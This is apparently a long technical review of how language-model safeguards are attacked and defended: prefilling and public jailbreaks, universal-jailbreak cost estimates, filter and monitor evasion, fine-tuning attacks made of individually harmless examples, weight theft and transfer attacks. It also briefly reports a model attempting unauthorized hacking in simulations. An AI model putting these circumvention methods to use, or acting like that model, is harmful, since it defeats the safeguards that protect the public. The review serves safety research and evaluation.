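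A preliminary test used a harmless marker phrase in place of false answers to check that a model can learn behavior that appears only after an attack. After training under simulated attack, Qwen3-14B produced the phrase in 0.55% of its normal responses and 99.98% of its responses once refusal was removed. After ordinary training, it produced the phrase in 78.31% of responses before the attack and 0.14% after it.

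With false answers, seven of the eight models he tested met the success criteria he had set in advance. After an attack, 51% to 90% of these models' answers to new hazardous requests contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail, according to the language model that judged them. Some attacked models make such mistakes even without the defense. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the rate was 45% without the defense and 73% with it. Across the seven models, the defense raised the rate by 27 to 84 percentage points.

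Repeated attempts also weaken this defense. An attacker can collect 64 answers to a request and take the most common value for each critical element. In tests of 24 requests per model, this produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of requests with Qwen3-14B, 25% with gemma-4-31B and 62.5% with Qwen3.5-27B. An attacker who can check the details independently will do better. The defense also fails if the developer has already published a clean version of the model. A flawed procedure may still be dangerous to attempt, since the judge assessed only whether it would work.

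Decoys don't protect against prompt attacks, because the unaltered model is meant to keep its original behavior. If a prompt gets past its refusals, the user may receive the correct answer. Someone who tested such a model only by removing the refusal direction would see mostly useless procedures and could overestimate how safe the model is behind an API.

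## Red-team tests of released models

Red-teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses before someone with bad intentions does. Outside testers of a released model often have no more access than an ordinary customer, so their results show what an attacker can achieve with text alone. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published several such tests of open-weight and API-served models in 2026.

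### Open-weight models

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (May 2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, in *Security Stress Test*. The model refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. The researchers then tried three attacks through DeepSeek's own API rather than running the model themselves.

| Attack | What the attacker has to control | Attacker's time | Success rate |
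|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak that was already public | User's message | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of special authority | User's message and system prompt | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefilling | User's message, system prompt and start of the answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The attack that needed the least access was also the quickest, taking 15 minutes. That doesn't include the time spent creating the attack, which someone had written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and posted on social media. It worked unchanged on the new model. If DeepSeek's API had external safeguards, they stopped almost none of these attacks.

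The attacked model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. This suggests that the loss of quality in jailbroken answers, which Souly and colleagues found in older models, now offers less protection. The FAR.AI report omits the number of requests and the identity of the judge, so its rates are hard to compare with those of other studies.

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reported that Moonshot AI's model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the testers wrote the opening of its answer. They used the same short opening every time, so an attacker would not have to write a new one for each request.

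When Moonshot introduced the model in October, it said that it had reduced the model's offensive hacking abilities and planned to publish the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A compliance rate can't show whether those abilities were reduced, because a model may agree to write an attack program but write a bad one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the hacking ability of the previous model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 and apparently had no refusals to overcome. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mentions no jailbreak and reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from trying to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or from attempting offensive operations. Security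 professionals develop exploits too, so a model that helps with them has not necessarily missed an obvious sign of bad intent.

Kimi K3 was less capable than the best US models. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Another test had 41 tasks on flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best models reached it in 20 tasks on average.

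AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so these figures overstate what a customer would get. A weaker model that agrees to help may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses.

Someone seeking harmful help from any of the three open-weight models in the areas tested therefore did not need an internal-state attack. Such an attack might still give different help, but if prompt attacks already succeed on 99% of requests, its success rate can hardly be higher. Any difference would have to appear in the quality of the answers.

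### Prefilling compared with edited weights

Struppek and colleagues tested prefilling attacks on 50 open-weight models from six providers, mainly using 179 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Two language models scored each answer for harmful helpfulness, and an attack counted as successful only if both scores were at least 0.8 out of 1. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

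For three of the models, the researchers also tested copies whose weights other people had edited to remove refusal. The table compares these copies with prefilling strategies not designed for a particular model.

| Model | Best single prefilling strategy, 5 tries | All prefilling strategies, 115 tries | Refusal removed from the weights, 5 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.2% | At least 99% | 98.3% |
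| Qwen3-Next Instruct | Over 90% | Nearly 100% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 32.4% | 75% | 78.2% |

On the first two models, text attacks did roughly as well as editing the weights. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, editing the weights was more than twice as successful for the same number of tries. But an opening written specifically for this model raised the success rate of prefilling to 54.8%. Cutting the model's reasoning short after that opening raised it to 83.8%, slightly above the rate for editing the weights. Much of the apparent advantage of editing the weights came from comparing it with text that didn't suit the model.

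In a preliminary comparison, another language model judged pairs of successful answers, one from the prefilled model and one from the edited weights, for clarity, completeness and depth. It chose the prefilled model's answer in 86.9% of pairs for gpt-oss-120b. For the two Qwen models, it chose the edited weights' answer in 85.8% of pairs for Instruct and 92.2% for Thinking. With the specially written opening, it chose the prefilled answer more often for Thinking, but still in only 28.5% of pairs. A prompt attack and an internal-state attack with similar success rates can therefore give help of different quality, and which gives better help can depend on the model.

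The gpt-oss results also show that prefilling can make a model less capable. When the researchers put their text at the start of the model's reasoning, the model usually recognized the request as forbidden, and all the strategies together succeeded on only 25% of requests. Bypassing the reasoning raised this to at least 99%, but it also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test, originally 96.2%, by 10 to 54 percentage points depending on the strategy. A tailored opening that kept the reasoning succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered the mathematics score by only 4.8 points. The researchers add that many harmful requests depend more on facts than on reasoning, so a model that has become worse at mathematics may still be dangerous.

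### Why prefilling rates disagree

Published attack success rates for prefilling differ widely, even for similar models. Mishra and colleagues measured 92.8% on Llama 3 8B, while Sheshadri and colleagues measured 48.8%. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis used a single line of code to reach up to 77% on Llama 3.1 8B and 95% on a Qwen model of the same size, according to Do.

The difference in judging probably explains part of the gap between the two Llama 3 figures, since Mishra and colleagues looked only for refusal phrases and Sheshadri and colleagues used the StrongREJECT grader. The two groups also used different requests and openings, so it is unknown how much of the gap is due to judging.

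The wording of a prefilled opening can by itself greatly change how often the attack succeeds. Struppek and colleagues averaged each strategy's success rate over six recent large models. A general expression of agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests, and an agreement that named the subject of the request succeeded on 47.1%. The best of the more elaborate strategies reached 73.7%. Openings that scrambled the text or broke it up were among the least effective. A tester who tried only the general agreement would have reported that prefilling usually fails, even though other openings work on the same models.

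Models also differ in how often they comply without prefilling. In 115 tries per request without prefilling, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, so prefilling could add at most 17 percentage points to its any-attack rate. Most of the Llama 3 and Llama 4 models also had high rates under repeated requests, whereas Kimi-K2-Thinking mostly refused. When a model often complies without prefilling, prefilling can accurately be described as almost completely successful, based on the final rate, or as having a small effect, based on the increase over repeated requests.

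For reasoning models, the attack success rate depends on which part of the output the judge scores. In several of these models, successful prefilling attacks put nearly all the harmful content in the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes because the reasoning was detailed and well organized. That choice makes sense for open-weight models, because anyone who runs one can read all of its output. In the cases where the final answer was a refusal, a provider that hides the reasoning would show users only that refusal.

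Someone with the weights can choose the opening that works best, discard failed answers and read the model's reasoning. For an open-weight model, the most relevant figure is therefore the highest success rate that a strict judge confirms, even if weaker openings make the average much lower.

### The leaderboard of API-served models

Models with external safeguards gave more varied results. In July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared four leading models through their providers' APIs: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The researchers broke known jailbreaks down into 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. They combined these into 1,500 attacks, of which 1,000 were random combinations and 500 came from an experienced red-teamer.

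The tests used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the testers first ran every attack on eight requests per area. Attacks that succeeded on at least half of these were tried on 24 more, and those that again succeeded on at least half were tried on all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of an area's requests counted as a universal jailbreak for that area.

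| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The red-teamer's experience made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert attacks were universal in at least one area, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Yet both sets of attacks exposed the same weak points, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their average success rates across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five areas. The random search predicted where a stronger attack would succeed but greatly underestimated how often, as did some internal-state attacks in Che and colleagues' experiments.

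Biology was better protected than the other areas. The random search found no universal jailbreak for it on any of the four models, and the expert attacks found none on Grok 4.5 either.

A language model judged whether each answer complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. It agreed with human reviewers on 89% of the 600 answers they also labeled. It missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks but counted only 2.3% of the failed ones as successful, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely to be too low than too high. The human reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in a random sample of 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models, so the zeros in the table are unlikely to come mainly from the judge missing harmful answers.

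The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. They cite recent research indicating that jailbreaks stop reducing answer quality once models are capable enough.

The security company F5 (2026) reached a similar ranking with its own index. In August it placed Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last.

### What the dollar figures measure

The average cost is what Timm and colleagues spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. The 63 jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 cost $58 each, or about $3,650 in total, and the 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $5,000 in total.

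An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten slight variations of the same attack are not much more useful than one. The researchers therefore also estimated what a single attacker would pay to find a reliable attack. In simplified form,

cost ≈ price per try × number of attacks tried × tries per attack.

The estimated number of attacks tried is low if many attacks work, but higher if the successful ones are near copies of each other. The estimate assumes that the attacker tests each attack on eight requests and runs a longer check, of about a hundred requests, only on those that pass, to keep the number of tries per attack low.

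By this estimate, a universal jailbreak cost between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5, depending on the area, and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both ranges exclude biology because the search found nothing there. Without the short initial test, the costs rose to between $719 and $954 for Grok and between about $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini. FAR.AI's public statement that both models broke for under $300 is true of the average cost, but the single-attacker estimate for Gemini is above $300 in every area included.

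The choice of measure also changes which area looks weakest. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the average cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in cyber at $24, which makes cyber its weakest area by that measure. In the estimate for a single attacker, cyber costs $206, the most of the four areas where Grok broke. One possible reason is that many of the successful cyber attacks were similar, which lowers the average cost but gives an attacker fewer distinct ways to break the model. The four models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried.

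Both figures include only API charges for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They leave out the labor of building those tools, the red-teamer's experience and the risk of getting caught. Working time, which the DeepSeek test reported in minutes, captures some of what the dollar figures omit. Dollars are a suitable measure for an automated search, which can run unattended, and hours for a person inventing and improving an attack. Once someone has published a working attack, as happened with DeepSeek-V3.2, the next person needs little time or money to use it.

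### What it means that a model held

None of the 1,500 attacks was universal in any area against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues estimate that if a universal jailbreak exists, finding one with their method would cost at least $14,200.

This figure follows from the number of failures. Suppose 3 in every 1,000 random attacks were universal. The chance that a sample of 1,000 would contain none is

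0.997^1000 ≈ 5%.

Finding none therefore suggests, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 3 in 1,000 are universal, and that an attacker would have to try more than 330 on average to find one. The researchers use limits like this to calculate the minimum cost.

The same figure of $14,200 appears for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and for every area on the two models that resisted the attacks. It reflects how far the researchers searched, so a larger search that also found nothing would have produced a higher figure. It doesn't show which of the two resistant models is safer or how much an attack on either would cost.

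The estimate also applies only to fixed attacks. The researchers excluded attacks that query a model repeatedly and adapt to its responses, because running them for so many combinations would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The results are therefore weaker evidence of robustness for those models.

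A model that held may still have answered some requests. An attack that succeeded on 30% of the requests in an area would probably have failed the first test on eight requests, and in any case it would have fallen short of the 75% needed to count as universal. That threshold fits an attacker who needs help with many steps of a project and wants one method that works for most of them. Someone with a single dangerous question may get an answer from an attack that the leaderboard does not count.

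### Newer models

Google and OpenAI have released new models since the leaderboard appeared. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company's public record of safety tests, includes two tests from November 2026. It measures the chance that a single attempt, using a jailbreak of one or several turns, breaks a model's safeguards. The chance was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons with Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% for chemical weapons with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

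These percentages can't show whether Google has improved on Gemini 3.1 Pro's leaderboard result, because FAR.AI looked for single attacks that work on most requests, whereas Gray Swan reports the chance that one attempt succeeds. A model could resist most attempts and still be vulnerable to a universal jailbreak that few of those attempts used.

If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have a 69% chance of at least one success against Gemini 4 Neon's chemical safeguards and a 25% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra's. Real attempts are not independent, because a prompt that has just failed will often fail again, so these numbers only illustrate the effect of repetition. The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the provider's other measures.

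### Filters and monitors

A prompt attack on an API has to get past the model's refusal training and past any filters around it. Suppose an attack gets a model to write harmful answers to 90% of requests, and an output filter stops 95% of those answers. The attacker then receives harmful answers to

0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%

of requests. The same attack on a downloaded copy without the filter would succeed on 90%. If the attacker also makes the model disguise its answers, so that the filter catches only half of them, the rate through the API rises to 45%. The attack's effect on the model is the same in all three cases.

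Timm and colleagues recommend that providers filter the input and the output separately, and note that encoded or indirect wording often gets past filters that read only text. They also recommend monitoring the model's reasoning, which may show that the model is about to comply even if its final answer is in code.

Another option is a classifier that reads the model's activations while the model writes. Timm and colleagues expect this to be harder to evade in many cases, because it draws on the model's own processing of the answer. This fits Chua and colleagues' finding that, under some prompt attacks, the signals for harmfulness and refusal return while the model writes its harmful answer. A monitor outside the model could still stop that answer before it reached the user.

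Anthropic began using classifiers of this general kind, called Constitutional Classifiers, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and their development included thousands of hours of red-teaming. OpenAI introduced layered safeguards with ChatGPT Agent two months later. Timm and colleagues think the strong results of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from more than a year of improving such systems. Their test doesn't separate the layers, so it can't show how much of the protection came from the filters and how much from refusal training.

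The leaderboard's results apply to whole products, which limits their use in a comparison with internal-state attacks. If someone stole the weights of Claude Fable 5, they would not get its external safeguards, and the model might be as easy to jailbreak as the open-weight models. An internal-state test of its weights could also give alarming results without testing the filters that an API user has to get past.

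Testers sometimes remove the filters deliberately. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI switched off the model's cyber classifiers to measure what the model would attempt on simulated hacking tasks if nothing intervened. It attempted unauthorized attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. This tested the model's own conduct, not jailbreaks, but in both kinds of test a rate measured without filters describes the model, and the public product may behave better.

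### Bans and patches

Monitoring adds a cost that no success rate includes. Suppose each attempt gets a harmful answer with probability *s*, leads to a ban with probability *b*, and otherwise simply fails. If attempts are independent, the chance that an attacker succeeds before losing the account is

*s* / (*s* + *b*).

With Gray Swan's 5.7% attack success rate for Gemini 4 Neon and an invented ban rate of 20% per attempt, the chance of succeeding before being banned is 0.057 / 0.257, or about 22%. With GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4%, it is about 6.5%. The attacker would need an average of about 4.5 accounts in the first case and 15 in the second. Without bans, an attacker who kept trying would eventually succeed against either model.

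How much this helps depends on how easily a banned person can open another account, so checks on customers' identity matter too. It also depends on whether the provider can observe the attacker's search for a jailbreak. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts in all. Even on Grok 4.5, only about one random attack in 16 was universal, so an attacker who tried each one on eight requests would send, on average, more than a hundred harmful requests before finding a universal one. A provider that watches for such patterns has many chances to notice. But someone who gets a finished jailbreak from a public forum may need only one request, and someone who runs an open-weight model can do all the searching unobserved.

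Providers can also respond after an attack becomes known. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public jailbreaks they collected partly because they expected providers to have blocked the exact wording. DeepSeek evidently had not blocked the jailbreak that worked on both of its models. It could still do so on its own API, but not on downloaded copies.

A new version does not always have better safeguards. The 500 expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two models that withstood the attacks, had no universal jailbreaks in the same test. A success rate for an API-served model therefore applies to one version on one date, and testers have to repeat the measurement whenever the provider changes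 the model or its filters.

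## How API users can gain internal access

Filters, bans and patches protect an API-served model only while the weights stay on the provider's computers and nobody else can change them. Some providers sell fine-tuning, which lets customers change the weights without seeing them. Attackers can also steal a copy of the weights, or use full internal access to an open-weight model to find attack prompts and then try them on a closed model.

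### Fine-tuning as a service

A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads example requests and the answers the model should give. The provider trains a version of the model on these examples and serves it to that customer through the API.

Qi led an early test of this route in 2023, fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Llama 2. According to a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI, 2024), ten harmful examples were enough to override many of the models' safeguards, and the training cost $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The tuned model then accepted many kinds of harmful request not among the examples, such as requests for malware. Training on examples that moderation tools did not flag also overrode safeguards.

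Providers now check both the training data and the tuned model. Microsoft screens training data on its Azure service by type and severity of harm, stops the job if it finds too much harmful content, and tests the tuned model before the customer can use it. According to its guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories, including violence, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model. Both companies tell the customer which categories caused the failure, which helps honest customers fix their data but also gives attackers feedback.

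*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning gave closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic StrongREJECT scores near the maximum of 1, while prompts alone generally had limited effect on the same models. OpenAI and Amazon, which hosted the Anthropic model, were screening training data at the time, but Google's Vertex AI was not. Each fine-tuning job cost about $50 on average and took between 1.5 and 4 hours. Three of the four OpenAI models tested for general knowledge kept roughly their original scores.

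In the study, prompts that worked better against an unaltered model also tended to work better when combined with fine-tuning. Weakness to prompts and weakness to fine-tuning therefore seem to be related in closed models too, although Murphy and colleagues caution that few of their prompts had much effect alone.

### Limits of screening one example at a time

Most screening judges each training example, and later each conversation, separately. OpenAI, for instance, rejected a dataset if too many individual examples violated its policies. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attack can consist entirely of examples and conversations that are harmless on their own. A filter that judges each one separately can't detect such an attack, however accurate its judgments are.

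The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this on OpenAI's service. Their fine-tuned models answered harmful multiple-choice questions about explosives and copyright violation. The attacks also evaded a stricter monitor that the researchers had built, which caught earlier fine-tuning attacks. But the models only chose among four answers, which is much less useful to a criminal than written instructions. The final tests also used just 61 questions on explosives and 39 on copyright.

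Looking for patterns across examples is harder, because training sets can be very large and customers also have many unrelated, harmless conversations with the tuned model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) proposes using a language model as an auditor for this task. The auditor can read the dataset, query the model before and after training, and compare the answers, and it then rates the risk of the whole fine-tuning job.

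Such an auditor has to be very accurate, because most customers are honest. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are malicious, and the auditor catches 8 of the malicious jobs but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Only 8 of the roughly 108 flagged jobs would be malicious. The provider must either pay people to review all the flagged jobs or turn away about 12 honest customers for each attacker.

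A provider can also intervene in the training itself. Hossain and colleagues describe defenses that add safety examples or change the training objective during fine-tuning, and others that repair the model afterwards. Someone training a downloaded copy can skip all of these, so the developer of an open-weight model has to rely on defenses built in before release, such as tamper-resistant training.

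### What the provider of fine-tuning can revoke

Even if screening fails, the provider has the training data and the tuned model, and can monitor how the customer uses the model. It can delete the model and ban the customer. It can also close its fine-tuning service, as OpenAI is doing. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never used fine-tuning lost access to it on May 7, 2026, and those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on July 2. From January 6, 2027, nobody will be able to start a new fine-tuning job. Customers can keep using the models they have already tuned until OpenAI retires the parent model.

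OpenAI's guide lists only GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions for supervised fine-tuning, so attackers can't tune the company's newest models this way. An attacker who tunes an older model gets only that model's abilities.

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open weights misses the underlying problem, because fine-tuning can remove the safeguards of any model a provider offers for tuning. Open and closed models do share this weakness, but OpenAI can end fine-tuning of its closed models on a set date, while no developer can stop people from fine-tuning copies they have already downloaded.

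The internal-state threat model therefore only partly applies. A realistic test would fine-tune the model through the provider's service, with its screening and filters on. Fine-tuning without those restrictions gives a more cautious estimate, but it allows attacks that customers can't carry out. A provider that tests only prompt attacks will miss what its fine-tuning customers can do.

### Theft and leaks of weights

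An attacker who steals the weights of an API-served model has the same access to it as to an open-weight model, so the internal-state threat model applies in full. The provider can't monitor or withdraw the stolen copy, though the attacker still needs enough hardware to run it.

Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5 to the public but limits Claude Mythos 5 to invited organizations because of its hacking ability. The two models have the same weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a post on the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), they differ in their classifiers, which block more requests to Fable 5. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also get the hacking ability that Anthropic withholds from the public.

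Anthropic protects its model weights under a standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). In its report on the standard, Anthropic says the security measures are meant to stop attackers who don't work for a state. They include controls on the software that staff computers can run, a rule that two people must authorize sensitive actions, and limits on how fast data can leave the network. If the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than 11 days, during which the company could notice the transfer.

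Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is more specific about which attackers the company's protections cover, according to ai.rud.is. They cover criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no leading developer, itself included, can reliably stop those insiders or states. The report lists ten security controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats about six of them from the public version, so outsiders can't fully judge how well the controls work.

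Outside assessors reached a similar view of state attackers. The research institute RAND has a five-level scale for the security of model weights. Level 3 should stop criminals and other groups without state backing, while levels 4 and 5 address states. The *Financial Times* reported on December 4, 2026, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not confirm the newspaper's account.

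Anthropic's objection matters more for criminals than for states, which the company already concedes it can't reliably stop. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully" at level 3. If she is right, the companies may also be vulnerable to some of the groups that Anthropic's standard is supposed to stop.

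The thief's identity also affects who can misuse the weights. A state may keep a stolen model secret for its own use. If someone posts the weights online, anyone with suitable hardware can attack them, as if the developer had published the model.

Anthropic expects theft of model weights to become harder to prevent. It is adding computing capacity at companies whose security varies, and attackers can use increasingly capable models themselves. Stricter identity checks and other defenses also make theft relatively more attractive, because they make it harder to use a model without safeguards in any other way. Closing a fine-tuning service could have the same effect, though only for the few attackers capable of stealing weights.

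### Stolen access without stolen weights

A security failure can also remove external safeguards without exposing the weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key. The key let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model was running without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights.

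In a longer failure, from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 authorized contractors who rated model answers used the models without those biology classifiers, in roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept, and its review flagged 62. Apart from deliberate safety tests, it found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

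The people in both cases could send prompts but could not change activations or weights, so the right threat model for them is a prompt attack on a model with fewer external safeguards. Testing the public product would underestimate what they could do, and an internal-state test would include access they never had. Anthropic could also end their access, which it could not do if they had stolen the weights, but it could not take back answers they had already received.

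### Prompts that transfer from open models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, use its gradients or activations to find a prompt attack, and send the finished prompt to a closed model. This is called transfer. A steering vector or an edited weight can't transfer, because the attacker can't apply it through the API. The closed model's provider sees the finished prompts but not the search that produced them.

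Transfer rates vary widely, even between related models. Akar's fitted text seldom worked on other Gemma models, while the public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked on every request to its successor. Text fitted by computer to one model's activations probably depends more on that model's details than a prompt written by a person does. But the two tests also used different models and requests, so they can't show how much of the difference in transfer comes from the kind of attack.

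No attack in FAR.AI's leaderboard test was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which both have layered external safeguards. But this is only indirect evidence about whether attacks transfer from open-weight models, because the researchers rewrote and combined public jailbreaks instead of first finding each attack on such a model.

A hypothetical example shows how much a filter can change an attacker's chances. Suppose an attacker finds 30 prompts on an open-weight model, and each has an independent 10% chance of getting a harmful answer from a closed one. Without filters, the chance that at least one succeeds is

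1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%.

If an output filter stops 95% of the harmful answers, each prompt's chance drops to 0.5%, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.995^30 ≈ 14%.

Prompts found by the same method tend to fail together, so the real chances would probably be lower. But a low transfer rate is little protection if the attacker can try many prompts and the provider has no other safeguards.

The internal-state threat model applies in full to the open-weight model where the attacker searches for prompts, but not to the closed target. To measure the risk of transfer, the provider would have to find attacks on open-weight models and send them to its product with the filters switched on. Changing the target's weights would not measure that risk. The provider can block prompts it has seen and ban the accounts that sent them, but it can't stop the search for new prompts.

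### Copies made by distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. In September 2026, US security agencies said that six AI companies in China had used distillation on a large scale to copy abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models (*NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, eSecurity Planet, 2026). The copier never gets the original weights but has full internal access to the new model. If the copier publishes the new model's weights, everyone else gets the same access.

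Anthropic's August report counts a distillation attempt as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to make a model measurably better at coding, hacking or biology tasks. To make this harder, the company summarizes Claude's reasoning before users see it and, for Fable 5, also has a smaller model paraphrase much of the text Claude writes between tool calls. When Anthropic trained other models on the altered transcripts, the models improved clearly less at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. According to ai.rud.is, the company describes these defenses as "not yet highly robust" against people who deliberately try to get around them. Anthropic can ban an account that collects transcripts, though a ban doesn't undo what a model has already learned from them.

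## Developers' worst-case tests before release

A developer can't recall published weights, so it has to judge the danger before release. A model's refusal rate is little help because refusal is so easy to remove. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI therefore trained private copies of it to be as capable as possible in two high-risk fields, biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI assumed that an attack on the safeguards would succeed and measured what the attacker would gain.

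### The assumed attacker

The study's threat model is an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. By comparison, the fine-tuning attacks in Che and colleagues' experiments took at most a few dozen training steps.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding desired answers. The first stage rewarded compliance with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without lowering general ability. The researchers then trained one copy of the model to search the web and answer specialist biology questions, and another to solve hacking puzzles. They released neither copy.

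They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, as a generous estimate of what someone could get from o3 through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. They did not train the three open-weight models further, and used jailbreak prompts where those models refused.

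### What the biology training added

Four tests covered biology, with scores given as percentages. The first covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually pick up in a laboratory. The second consists of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. In the last two, the model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, with published procedures in one test and unpublished ones in the other.

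| Model | Tacit knowledge | Threat questions | Published procedures | Unpublished procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, safeguards intact | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusal removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusal removed, web search | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Refusal removed, web search, biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
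| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, refusal removed, web search | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 80 | About 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

Removing refusal made a large difference only on the threat questions, which the ordinary model always refused to answer. The other three tests cover legitimate laboratory work, which the model rarely refused to discuss. Web search then added 8.4 points on the tacit knowledge test, and the specialist training added 0.3 to 4.6 points on each test. Most of the attacker's gain came from removing refusal and adding web search, which take fewer resources than specialist training.

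Wallace and colleagues write that the fully trained model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge, but the scores in their figures put it 1.2 points behind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also gives the 1.2-point deficit. The difference hardly matters, since some of the study's margins of error are several points wide. On the two procedure tests, o3 clearly outscored the fully trained model, and both scored below the experts.

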